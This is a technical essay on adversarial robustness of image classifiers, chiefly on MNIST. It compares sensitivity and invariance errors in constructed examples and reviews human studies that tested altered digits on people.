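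On MNIST, this share is probably substantial. Training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, so the half-distance rule gives every training digit a radius of at least 0.368, which is larger than the usual 0.3. Yet by changing pixels by no more than 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues got people to agree on a new label for 21 of 100 random test digits. Unless training digits are very different from test digits in this respect, the rule would force errors around roughly a fifth of the training digits. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) cites the distances between classes to support its assumption that training radii are comparatively small, but a radius can be small compared with those distances and still exceed ε*(x).

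Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, acknowledge the problem in a more recent proposal. They measure how far a change δ moves an image x towards training images z of other classes:

threat(x, δ) = max over z of ⟨δ, u⟩ / (β‖z − x‖), where u = (z − x) / ‖z − x‖.

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the change in the direction of z (negative values count as zero), and the model's prediction must stay the same under every change with a threat of at most 1. With β = 1, the allowed changes can reach z. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the true label changes before that, so the distance to z is only an upper limit on the safe distance. They therefore set β to 1/2, which they describe as a heuristic. The allowed images are then exactly those at least as close to x as to every chosen z. Apart from its edge, this is the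 region V_x for L2 distance, computed from a sample of the data, and it has the same weakness.

They also define an exact version that uses the true class boundary in each direction, and prove that the true labelling is fully robust under it. Computing it requires knowing the true labelling, as does computing a fully aligned distance. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* proposes replacing local invariance with local equivariance, so that the model's prediction changes when the labels do. This also requires some knowledge of how labels change between the images in the dataset.

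### The assumption that would close the gap

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* assumes that the human labeller is a Bayes optimal classifier, since people usually supplied the labels. This is reasonable for images in the data, but it does not settle how people would label images that never occur, because Bayes optimality does not constrain those labels. The paper notes that separable classes can have several Bayes optimal rules. With only A and C in the data, cutoffs at 10 and 13.5 are both Bayes optimal, but only the cutoff at 10 matches people's labels.

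The missing assumption is that people agree with the reference classifier on every image inside the required regions that they can label. This would hold if the data distribution covered all the images that people can label. The nearest differently labelled image in the data would then also be the nearest one anywhere, and no radius could exceed ε*(x). The assumption would also hold if people gave each unfamiliar image the label of its nearest neighbour in the data, but the shifted 1 shows why pixel distance is a poor predictor of what people see.

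Coverage is doubtful even for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues describe typical datasets as cleaned-up subsets of the images that people can label. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so they suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their label-changing digits. If so, collecting more data of the same kind would not bring the radii below ε*(x). A neighbourhood-consistent method would converge to the reference classifier's labels, including its wrong labels for images between the classes.

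## Constructed examples in which both errors can be calculated

Nobody knows the exact class-change distance ε*(x) of a real digit. In a constructed task, the designer sets the true label of every input, so we can calculate both errors and trace each one to a property of the classifier.

### Constant and linear classifiers

Suppose ten digits are equally common and a classifier labels every image 3. Its robust error is 90% at every radius, all of it from images it misclassifies before they are altered. It makes no sensitivity errors, because its prediction never changes. Its rate of invariance errors is the share of images that are 3s and have a label-changing image within ε, which rises to 10% as the radius grows. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe such a classifier in statistical terms in *Adversarial Attack Type I*. For the digit 3, it has no false negatives, but every other digit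 is a false positive.

A linear classifier can make both errors. It multiplies the image x by a matrix A to get one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Adding a change Δ to the image changes the scores by AΔ. The L2 length of that change obeys

σ_min ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖AΔ‖ ≤ σ_max ‖Δ‖,

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values of A, the most and the least by which A can stretch an input. Jacobsen and colleagues connect σ_max with sensitivity and σ_min with invariance. If σ_max is 10 and σ_min is 0.1, a change of length 0.5 moves the scores by 5 in one direction and by only 0.05 in another. Training could reduce σ_max to 1 and leave σ_min at 0.1, because the two values are independent in a general matrix.

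Some changes to the image leave every score exactly as it was. These changes form the null space of A. Because A maps 784 pixels to ten scores, the scores depend on at most ten independent directions, so the null space has at least 774 dimensions.

The singular values of A don't fully determine either error. Dividing A by 10 divides all of them by 10, but no prediction changes, because the gaps between the scores shrink by the same factor. The singular values also don't depend on the oracle, and ignoring a direction is a mistake only if moving along it can change the oracle's label.

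Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has three features, here called a, b and c. The oracle uses a and b, while the classifier uses a and c, so they call c "unnecessary" and b "missing". Suppose, for example, that the data consist of the points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), the true label is the sign of a + b, and the classifier predicts the sign of a + wc. It classifies both points correctly for any w ≥ 0.

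Starting from (1, 1, 1), lowering c alone by more than 1 + 1/w changes the prediction but not the true label. This threshold is 1.1 if w is 10 and 2 if w is 1, and no change in c is enough if w is 0. Lowering b alone by more than 2 changes the true label but not the prediction, whatever w is. The matrix A is the single row (1, 0, w). Reducing w lowers its only nonzero singular value, √(1 + w²), but the direction of b stays in the null space. A defence that stops a classifier from using unnecessary features can therefore leave it still ignoring features it needs.

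### A digit classifier that rounds every pixel

On MNIST, a simple way to resist L-infinity changes is to round every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, before a network classifies the image. If every pixel in the original images is exactly 0 or 1, no change smaller than 0.5 can push a pixel across the threshold, so the network receives the same input for every image in a ball of radius ε < 0.5. The classifier's robust accuracy at that radius therefore equals its ordinary accuracy. For the same reason, it makes an invariance error around every correctly classified image whose class-change distance is at most ε.

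*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) proves that rounding can reduce the number of training images needed for robustness on a constructed dataset. Each pixel is −1 or 1, and the two class templates are exact opposites. Every pixel of an image matches its class template with a probability slightly above one half. Rounding each pixel to −1 or 1 undoes any L-infinity change below 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. With rounding, one training image is enough, with high probability, for a robust error of at most 1%. Without rounding, a linear classifier can be robust only within a much smaller radius, which shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Even at radii of that order, the number of training images it needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

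Real MNIST digits are only approximately black and white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) found about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1. The rest, about 78 of the 784 pixels in an image, lie in between, and a pixel at 0.4 crosses the rounding threshold of 0.5 after a change of just over 0.1. These grey pixels help explain why Schott and colleagues' rounding network had only 64% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.3.

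The rounding step also discards differences that people can see. The 1 in the earlier example is a white bar two pixels wide and 20 long on a black background. Darkening this bar from brightness 1 to 0.51 and brightening the 16 pixels of a horizontal top bar from 0 to 0.49 produces an almost evenly grey 7, at an L-infinity distance of 0.49 from the original. Rounding turns the vertical bar white and the top bar black again, so the network receives exactly the original 1. At a distance of 0.3, the two bars would have brightness 0.7 and 0.3, and only a test with people could establish whether they still read a 7.

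Jacobsen and colleagues show a similar pair, a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding. The network cannot learn to separate such images with further training, because rounding removes the difference between them before the network receives them.

### Two spheres and ten ignored dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task with a known class boundary in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier must determine which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the shared centre with a cutoff of 1.15 classifies every point correctly.

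Jacobsen and colleagues studied a slightly worse classifier that uses only the first 490 coordinates. It predicts "outer" if the length of this part of the input is above a cutoff b, and "inner" otherwise. They set b halfway between the largest such length among the inner training points and the smallest among the outer ones. They plotted how accuracy fell as the allowed change grew, but we can also calculate the typical sizes of the changes directly.

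On average, the used coordinates contain 490/500, or 98%, of a point's squared length. This gives the following typical lengths:

| Sphere | Full length | Used part (490 coordinates) | Ignored part (10 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1 | √0.98 ≈ 0.990 | √0.02 ≈ 0.141 |
| Outer | 1.3 | 1.287 | 0.184 |

With about a thousand training points on each sphere, b is close to 1.13. The classifier gets an outer point wrong only if the ten coordinates it ignores contain more than 24% of the point's squared length, compared with the usual 2%. The chance of this is roughly one in 10²⁴, so no ordinary test set would reveal the flaw.

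An attacker can find it easily. In this experiment, the attacker may move a point along its own sphere or onto the other one, so the true label is always clear.

The used part of a point on the inner sphere is never longer than 1, which is below b, so the classifier labels the entire inner sphere correctly and no sensitivity errors are possible there. But the attacker can cause an invariance error by leaving the used coordinates alone and stretching the ignored ones until the full length is 1.3. The ignored part grows from 0.141 to √(1.3² − 0.98) ≈ 0.843, a change of about 0.70. This moves the point to the outer sphere, but the prediction is still "inner".

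A smaller change is enough if the used part can also grow, to just under 1.13. The ignored part then only has to reach √(1.3² − 1.13²) ≈ 0.643, and the total change is √(0.140² + 0.501²) ≈ 0.52.

**Points on the outer sphere.** The attacker can shrink the used part from 1.287 to just under 1.13 and stretch the ignored part from 0.184 to 0.643. The full length stays at 1.3, so the true label is unchanged, but the prediction switches to "inner". This sensitivity error has size √(0.157² + 0.459²) ≈ 0.48. An invariance error is impossible here because the classifier never labels a point on the inner sphere "outer".

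A test for sensitivity errors that used mostly inner points would therefore make this classifier look nearly perfect. The division between the spheres depends on the attacker having to stay on them. If points between the spheres also had true labels, with the cutoff at 1.15, some would have a used part longer than 1.13 but a full length below 1.15. The classifier would wrongly call these points "outer", creating sensitivity errors for inner points and invariance errors for outer ones.

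The usual robust error would also count some correct predictions as failures, for example when an inner point moves straight outwards by 0.3 and the classifier switches to "outer".

Training can produce the same blind spot. Tang and colleagues trained a network with 90 hidden units on spheres in 100 dimensions, using 64 million points. Its error rate on 100,000 test points was below 0.01%, but a network of that form and width must ignore at least ten directions. Gilmer and colleagues trained a similar network on spheres in 2,000 dimensions, using 1,000 hidden units, half the number a perfect solution requires. They estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. They also calculated that a classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of its input and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

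### A feature that is too robust

The sphere classifier fails because it leaves out information. A classifier can also fail by relying on a feature that happens to predict the label in its dataset and is very hard to alter. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust, and built a two-class task that contains one. A hidden value z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 2 features:

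- x₁ = z/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent and normally distributed, with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle's label is sign(x₁). Since x₁ is always −1/2 or 1/2, no L-infinity change smaller than 1/2 can alter the true label.

The constant k controls how closely the other features follow the label. Each of x₃ to x_{d+2} is weak by itself, but their combination s = (x₃ + … + x_{d+2})/√d has mean z and variance k. In the world at large k is high, for example 100, and these features are nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues then suppose that the people who assemble a dataset "sanitise" it by removing unusual inputs. This leaves x₁ alone but reduces the random variation in everything else, so k falls to 1 + α for a small α. Accidental correlations become strong:

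| Data | k | sign(x₂) matches the oracle | sign(s) matches the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sanitising | 100 | 50.5% | 54% |
| After sanitising, α = 0.1 | 1.1 | 95.5% | 83% |

Finally, the labellers make random mistakes, so the recorded label y differs from the oracle's label with a small probability δ. Tramèr and colleagues added this noise so that a classifier could not trivially learn the oracle's rule from the data. They then state Lemmas 6 and 7 of their paper.

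**Lemma 6 (sensitivity).** The Bayes optimal classifier on the sanitised data agrees with the oracle with probability at least 1 − δ. An L-infinity change of size proportional to 1/√d reduces this agreement to 0%.

In the published proof, sign(x₁) matches the recorded label with probability 1 − δ, and the optimal classifier is the sign of a weighted sum of the features, in which each weak feature has a weight of order 1/√d. Changing each of the d weak features by an amount of order 1/√d shifts the sum by a constant, because d × (1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1. If that constant is large enough, the prediction flips, while x₁ barely changes and the true label stays the same.

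The second half of the lemma doesn't follow from the model as stated. Once x₁ is known, the other features contain no further information about y, because the labelling mistakes are random. The Bayes optimal classifier is therefore sign(x₁), which gives the weak features no weight and agrees with the oracle on every altered input. The model by Tsipras and colleagues that inspired the task doesn't have this problem, because its noise affects x₁ itself and the weak features help to correct it.

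In a footnote, Tramèr and colleagues mention another option, making x₁ hard to learn. In the extreme case, a classifier cannot use x₁ at all. With α = 0.1, the best rule is then the sign of 3.04x₂ + 1.82s, where the weights come from the odds of z = 1 given each feature. This rule agrees with the oracle about 96% of the time. If d is 10,000, changing every weak feature by 0.1 shifts s by 10 and reduces the agreement almost to zero. The lemma's conclusion about sensitivity still holds in this case, but the rule doesn't reach the 1 − δ agreement that the lemma guarantees.

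**Lemma 7 (invariance).** The classifier sign(x₂) has an accuracy above 1 − α/2 even under L-infinity changes of up to 0.99, but it agrees with the oracle 0% of the time under changes of this size.

The proof uses the fact that x₂ is always −1 or 1, so a change of 0.99 cannot alter its sign. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore the probability that x₂ matches the label. Without labelling mistakes, this is (1 + 1/(1 + α))/2, which is greater than 1 − α/2. If the classifier is wrong about an input, its prediction already disagrees with the true label. If it is right, the attacker can move x₁ past zero with a change of just over 0.5 and leave x₂ alone, which flips the true label but not the prediction. Every input therefore has a point within 0.99 where the prediction and the true label disagree.

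The published bound ignores labelling mistakes, so it holds only if the fraction of wrong labels, δ, is below α²/2. With α = 0.1, that is fewer than one wrong label in 200. A few more mistakes would lower the accuracy slightly below 95% without affecting the argument.

The next table compares the two classifiers for α = 0.1 and no labelling mistakes. Each entry gives the robust error plus the rate of invariance errors.

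| Radius ε | sign(x₁), the true labelling | sign(x₂), the overly robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0% + 0% | 4.5% + 0% |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 100% + 0% | 4.5% + 95.5% |

At a radius of 0.4, the true labelling has the lower robust error, as it should. At 0.6 the ranking reverses, and a benchmark would report 95.5% robust accuracy for the classifier that ignores the defining feature and 0% for the classifier that is always right.

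### Which feature withstands the larger change

Tsipras and colleagues' model has a more favourable outcome than Tramèr and colleagues' because its most robust feature is also the one that best indicates the class. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats that feature as the one the oracle uses. Under this reading, changes that fool an ordinary classifier don't alter the true label, but changes that fool a robust classifier tend to, so the robust classifier's new prediction may be correct. In Tramèr and colleagues' model, the accidental feature x₂ withstands larger changes than x₁, so training at a large radius favours the wrong feature.

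Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) work out when this happens for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They divide the inputs into core features, which determine the output, and spurious features, which are only correlated with the core ones. For a model with weights θ, the loss under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and c₁ ≈ 0.80 and c₂ ≈ 0.36 are constants. The term ε‖θ‖_q penalises large weights, and the way it measures them depends on the attack.

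For L2 changes, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights. One weight of 1 has length 1, but four weights of 1/4 have length 1/2, so spreading weight onto spurious features lowers the penalty. For L-infinity changes, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight does not lower the penalty. A spurious feature then helps only if its values are larger than those of the core features, because it needs less weight for the same effect.

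A score based on the overly robust feature, x₂, is less sensitive to perturbations than one based on x₁. A score of −1 or 1 requires a weight of 2 on x₁ but a weight of 1 on x₂. An L-infinity change of ε can therefore move the score by 2ε if it depends on x₁ and by ε if it depends on x₂.

### Why such models can fit and generalise on real data

Training a model at too large a radius could fail because it would require two labels for one image. Tramèr and colleagues say that fitting the training data at radius ε requires differently labelled images to be more than ε apart. If both images have balls of radius ε around them, however, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the midpoint lies in both balls.

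The table sets the smallest L-infinity distances that Yang and colleagues measured against 2ε at several radii.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest differently labelled training images | Closest test image to a differently labelled training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |

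The training images are far enough apart in every row except MNIST at 0.4. In that row, at least one pair of balls around images with different labels overlaps, so no classifier can be perfectly robust on the whole training set. A classifier can still be robust on most of the set, because 0.737 is the distance between only the closest pair.

Separation makes a perfect fit possible but does not ensure that a model will be robust on new images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 44% on the test images. A small network on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, reached almost 100% on the training images and 97% on the test images. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that separation did not predict the best training radius well. The most accurate models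 used less than a fifth of the radius based on separation on CIFAR-10, and about twice that radius on two-dimensional data.

The spheres show that a classifier can fit its training data and still generalise badly. The classes are 0.3 apart, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that copying the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere. Two random outer points are typically 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.84 apart, while an outer and an inner point are only √(1 + 1.3²) ≈ 1.64 apart, so unless the training set is enormous, the nearest neighbour of a new outer point is almost always an inner one. Yang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the whole class instead of a sample from it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term "misalignment problem" for cases where an example is closer to another class than to its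 own, and treats this as separate from the distance between classes.

To generalise at a large radius, a model therefore needs a feature that predicts the labels of new images and also withstands large changes to those images. Tramèr and colleagues infer that MNIST contains such features, because the certified model of Zhang and colleagues provably keeps the original label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 around most test digits. The inference is sound almost by definition, since the model's own prediction is such a feature. It does not show which properties of the digits the model relies on.

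Their concrete candidate is the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. They presume that this count has little to do with being an 8 in general, since it depends heavily on the thickness of the pen. They report that it is fairly predictive of the 8 in MNIST, but give no figure. It is also robust to L-infinity changes of 0.4, because pixels near 0 or 1 stay on the same side of 1/2. Suppose someone brightens the background of an 8 from 0 to 0.4 and fades the strokes on its left side from 1 to 0.6. The pixel count stays the same, but the rest of the digit now stands out far more than the left side, and some people may read a 3.

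### From constructed tasks to trained networks

A single constructed example can refute a general claim, such as the claim that a model with high robust accuracy must agree with the oracle inside the ball. But it can't show how often trained networks fail in the same way, because that depends on the features they learn.

The rounding classifier has a fairly direct link to real networks. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* cites evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn filters that act as thresholds. In its own experiments, adding such filters by hand made ordinarily trained MNIST networks nearly as robust as the best then known at a radius of 0.1. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take a wide range of values. Rounding is therefore a plausible explanation for robustness on MNIST and the insensitivity to meaningful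 changes that comes with it, but it does not plausibly explain either one on photographs.

The geometry of the spheres carries over less well. Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with a small but fixed error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most of its points, and the networks they trained came near this limit. To look for a similar limit on MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from a digit in L2 distance. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Digits vary mainly along a few directions, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction, so the errors of a digit classifier could in principle be much further away.

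There is also some evidence that robust training increases reliance on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five datasets of photographs and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained networks did. This supports the mechanism but does not measure invariance errors, because changing the background does not change the true label.

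The overly-robust-features model also predicts that training at a radius below 0.5 should be harmless, because the true labelling has the lower robust error there. Results on real digits seem to contradict this. Tramèr and colleagues report that MNIST networks trained at radii as small as 0.1 match human labels on altered digits less often than an undefended network does.

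## Making label-changing MNIST digits and testing them on people

Researchers need altered digits that stay close to the originals but that people assign to a new class, so that they can compare a model's labels with people's. Tramèr and colleagues made such digits without using any classifier. Human labels are expensive, so they wanted people to label one set of images that could then be used to test every model.

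The method searches for a small change that moves an image x into another class. The size of that change is an upper limit on the class-change distance ε*(x). The method takes an existing digit of another class, fits it over x as closely as possible, and changes x to resemble that digit.

### Fitting one digit over another

For a test image x with label y, the search has these steps:

1. Take the training images whose label is not y.
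2. Make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels horizontally or vertically, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
3. Find the copy that is nearest to x under the chosen distance.
4. Change x so that it resembles this copy.

The copies are needed because differences in position and slant account for much of the pixel distance between two digits, as in the earlier example of the shifted 1. Once the digits overlap, most of the remaining distance comes from their difference in shape.

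The method assumes that rotating or shifting a digit this much does not change its label. Tramèr and colleagues checked this with human labellers and dropped the candidates that failed. They found that the attack succeeded more often if they first removed the least typical 20% of training images. They did not try to make the search fast, and it takes minutes per image.

### An 8 that becomes a 3

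Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the L0 version with a handwritten 8. The method takes the nearest training image of another class, a 3, and moves it until it fits over the 8. It then keeps only the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, a threshold they call arbitrary.

Some of these pixels help turn an 8 into a 3, but others differ only because two people drew their curves differently. The method therefore groups the changed pixels with spectral clustering, a standard technique for finding groups of related points. Here it finds three groups, and only one matters for reading the digit.

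Each group can be applied to the 8 or left out, which gives 2³ = 8 candidates. One candidate leaves out the important group and fails. Another looks like a 3 but has unnecessary pixels at the bottom. The best one applies only the important group.

The method ranks candidates with a generative network trained to produce digits of a requested class, so that a person doesn't have to inspect every one. The network estimates how likely each candidate is as an example of its class. Picking candidates this way halves the number of changed pixels on average. The network is not one of the classifiers under test, and people still decide what the final image shows.

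The successful L0 images differ from their originals in 25.9 pixels on average, with a median of 25. Every altered pixel changes by more than 0.5, so none of these images is inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 or 0.4, and a different attack is needed to make images that are.

### Faint changes to every pixel

Under L-infinity, every pixel can change by up to ε whatever happens to the others, so there is no need to choose between groups of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues restrict the search to target classes that they had found convincing. For example, they always match a 1 with a 7 or a 4. They then move each pixel of x towards the same pixel of the fitted target t, as far as ε allows:

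x′ᵢ = xᵢ + min(ε, max(−ε, tᵢ − xᵢ)).

Suppose the original is an 8, the target is a 3, and both are purely black and white. At ε = 0.3, the strokes of the 8 that the 3 lacks fade from brightness 1 to 0.7, and any strokes of the 3 that the 8 lacks only reach 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the old strokes have brightness 0.6 and the new ones 0.4. Below ε = 0.5, the old strokes are always brighter than the new ones, which is probably one reason this attack works less well than the L0 attack.

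Tramèr and colleagues also made L-infinity examples by hand. They built an image editor that lets a person change individual pixels but enforces the distance limit. One of the researchers edited 50 random test digits in whatever way seemed to change the class.

A person can use tricks that the formula above doesn't account for, such as hiding an old stroke by brightening the black background next to it. This reduces the contrast between the stroke and its surroundings to 1 − 2ε, while a new stroke on untouched black has a contrast of ε. At a radius of 0.3, the old stroke still has more contrast than the new one (0.4 against 0.3), but at 0.4 it has less (0.2 against 0.4). The two are equal at ε = 1/3, so a skilled editor may find a radius of 0.4 far easier to work with than 0.3.

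### What 40 people saw

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified MNIST digits and half chosen at random from the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

All the labellers gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Carelessness therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement about the altered digits.

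The table gives the published success rates and the lower counts from the text of Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 workshop paper.

| Attack | Images | Label changed, published tables | Label changed, 2019 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, automated | 100 | 55% | 48% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 100 | 21% | 14% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% | not tested |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 100 | 37% | not tested |
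| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% | not tested |

The figure of 50 images for each hand-made row is partly an inference. Tramèr and colleagues mention 50 edited digits, while *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) counts 100 hand-made images in the published set. Both counts would fit 50 images at each radius.

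With so few images, some of the differences could be due to chance. At 0.3, a 95% confidence interval for the hand-made images is about 16% to 40%, so 26% is not clearly better than the automated 21%. At 0.4, the interval is about 76% to 94%, far above the automated 37%.

These rates are minimum estimates of how many digits have a label-changing image in the ball, because a failed attack does not show that there is none. At 0.4, the automated search found one for about a third of digits, but a person with an editor found one for nearly nine in ten, so an automated estimate can be far too low. By the lower bound derived earlier, any classifier's robust error and rate of invariance errors at this radius must add up to at least about 88%, give or take the sampling error. At 0.3, the hand-made images support a minimum of only about 26%. A better editor or search could raise that number, but one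 person's attempts suggest that label-changing images are much harder to make at 0.3.

The L0 rate means something different because the L0 attack has no fixed radius. It changes as many pixels as necessary, and half of the successful images changed 25 or more. The attack succeeded on 55% of the test digits, but it found a label-changing image within 25 pixels for only about half of those, or somewhat more than a quarter of all test digits.

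### Two counts of the same images

The 2019 paper gives different results in its text and its table. According to the text, at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 L0 images and on the original label for 34, with no such agreement on the remaining 18. The table gives a success rate of 55%. For L-infinity at 0.3, the text gives 14 changed and 74 unchanged images, which leaves 12 undecided, while the table gives a success rate of 21%.

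The 2020 paper gives 55 in both places and attributes it to the 70% rule, but it still reports 34 unchanged and 18 undecided images, for a total of 107. The 34 and 18 are probably left over from the earlier text.

The lower counts probably use the 70% rule and the higher ones a plurality, the label more people chose than any other. Neither paper states this, but both report using the plurality to decide which images to test models on. If a plurality chose a new label for seven of the 18 undecided L0 images, the count would rise from 48 to 55. If the same were true of seven of the 12 undecided L-infinity images, that count would rise from 14 to 21.

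The models' scores support this. In the 2019 paper, one model gave the new label to exactly one L-infinity image and scored 5%, which fits one image out of 21 (4.8%) but not one out of 14 (7.1%). In the 2020 paper, a score of 80% on the L0 images fits 44 out of 55, while no whole number of images out of 48 rounds to 80%. The sets used for testing therefore seem to have contained 21 and 55 images, and both papers describe those sets as plurality sets.

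The difference matters most at the usual MNIST radius of 0.3. If this explanation is right, the automated attack produced a label change that people clearly agreed on for about one digit in seven, rather than one in five. The 37% at 0.4 may also be a plurality count, since most of the models' scores there match whole numbers out of 37. Either way, the balls contain label-changing images. But for some of the 55 and 21 images used to test models, a large minority of people may have chosen the original label, so a model that also chose it was not clearly wrong.

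### Why 112 altered pixels can leave a digit readable

An older experiment seems to conflict with these results. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) found that people could usually still read a digit when up to 14.29% of its pixels (112 of 784) had changed. That is more than four times the median number of pixels changed in the L0 attack.

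Their attack tried to make a network predict a chosen wrong digit. It calculated how each pixel affected the network's score for every class, turned the two most useful pixels fully white, and repeated the calculation. It stopped once the network predicted the chosen digit or the attack had changed about 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average.

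Papernot and colleagues then recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

- **Unaltered digits:** 74 people saw 222 digits and named 95.3% of them correctly.
- **Digits with varying numbers of white pixels added:** 184 people judged 1,707 images. They named about 90% correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, and 71% above that threshold.
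- **Digits with varying changes in brightness:** 203 people judged 5,355 images and named 95% correctly overall. This fell to about 90% when the chosen pixels changed by the full range from black to white.

(These groups add up to 461 people, so some participants presumably took part more than once.)

Changing up to 112 pixels therefore lowered people's accuracy by only about five percentage points compared with unaltered digits. Yet in Tramèr and colleagues' study, changing about 25 pixels was often enough to make people see another digit. The results are compatible because the attacks choose pixels differently. Papernot and colleagues' attack picks the pixels that most affect the network, which can be specks scattered over the background that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues' attack picks pixels that together add or remove part of a stroke, so the result resembles a real digit of another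 class.

The distinction isn't absolute, because the pixels that affect a network may also look like a digit. When Papernot and colleagues ran their attack on an all-black image, the images it produced for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable as those digits.

The 2015 figures describe what usually happens to an image's label under an attack on a particular network, whereas the class-change distance depends only on the closest image of another class. A single 20-pixel change that turns a 3 into a 5 makes this distance small, even if almost all 100-pixel changes leave the 3 readable. For the same reason, the L0 attack does not show that most 25-pixel changes alter the label.

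### Labels assigned by an algorithm

Rauter and colleagues concluded that Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm for altering images "does not correctly determine the labels" of the images it makes. Ten people labelled 500 of these images, and the most common answer for each became its human label. Rauter and colleagues do not report how often the algorithm's labels differed from the human ones. They recommend using human labels to retrain networks on such images, although asking people about every image is slower than letting the algorithm assign the labels.

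The paper is not entirely clear about which label it attributes to the algorithm. It defines this as the label of "the starting input", which most naturally means the original test digit. In that case, a successful attack should produce a mismatch with people's labels. If the phrase instead means the training digit that served as the target, a mismatch shows that the image failed to become that digit.

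Neither the original class nor the target class would be a reliable label. In the original study, the automated L-infinity attack at 0.4 changed the label of 37 out of 100 images. Labelling all 100 with their original class would therefore be wrong about 37 times, and labelling them with the target class would be wrong, or at least unsupported by people's answers, at least 63 times. The algorithm is useful for generating candidates, but it can't determine which ones succeeded.

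Software testing has a similar problem. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared five tools that look for images on which a classifier fails. For MNIST, each tool started with the digit 5 and produced 100 images that the classifier did not label as a 5. Two Mechanical Turk workers assessed each image, and they could also answer that it was not a handwritten digit. The study left out images on which they disagreed.

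The tools DLFuzz and DeepXplore, which change pixels directly, kept the original label on 99% and 92% of the valid images. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which make their changes inside a generative network so that the result still looks like a natural digit, kept it on only 58% and 54%. People no longer saw a 5 in the remaining images, so the classifier's supposed mistakes on them may have been correct answers.

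Looking like a real digit is poor evidence that an image has kept its label. Automatic validity checks accepted at least 90% of the images from both generative tools, because the checks test whether an image resembles the training data, and a clean 6 does so as well as a clean 5. The same checks rejected 65% of DeepXplore's images, which often had a grey background, although people usually still saw a 5. None of the tools had to stay within a norm ball of a fixed radius, so we can infer little about ε*(x) from these percentages.

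### How many people a study needs

The 70% rule becomes less reliable when only a few people see each image. In the 2019 study, 40 people each judged about 50 altered digits, giving 2,000 answers. If these were spread evenly over 200 altered images, each image got ten answers, so at least seven people had to agree on a new label. The table shows how often an image would pass this test by chance if people answered independently.

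| Share of all people who would see the new digit | Passes with 10 answers | Passes with 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | less than 1% |
| 60% | 38% | 13% |
| 80% | 88% | 96% |

With ten answers per image, an image that splits people evenly has about a one-in-six chance of counting as a label change. These errors partly cancel over 100 images, so they affect the overall success rate less than they affect any single image's label. But a model's agreement with people depends on the individual labels, and at 0.3 there were only 21 of them. If the 2020 study spread the same number of answers over its larger set of images, each image would have had even fewer.

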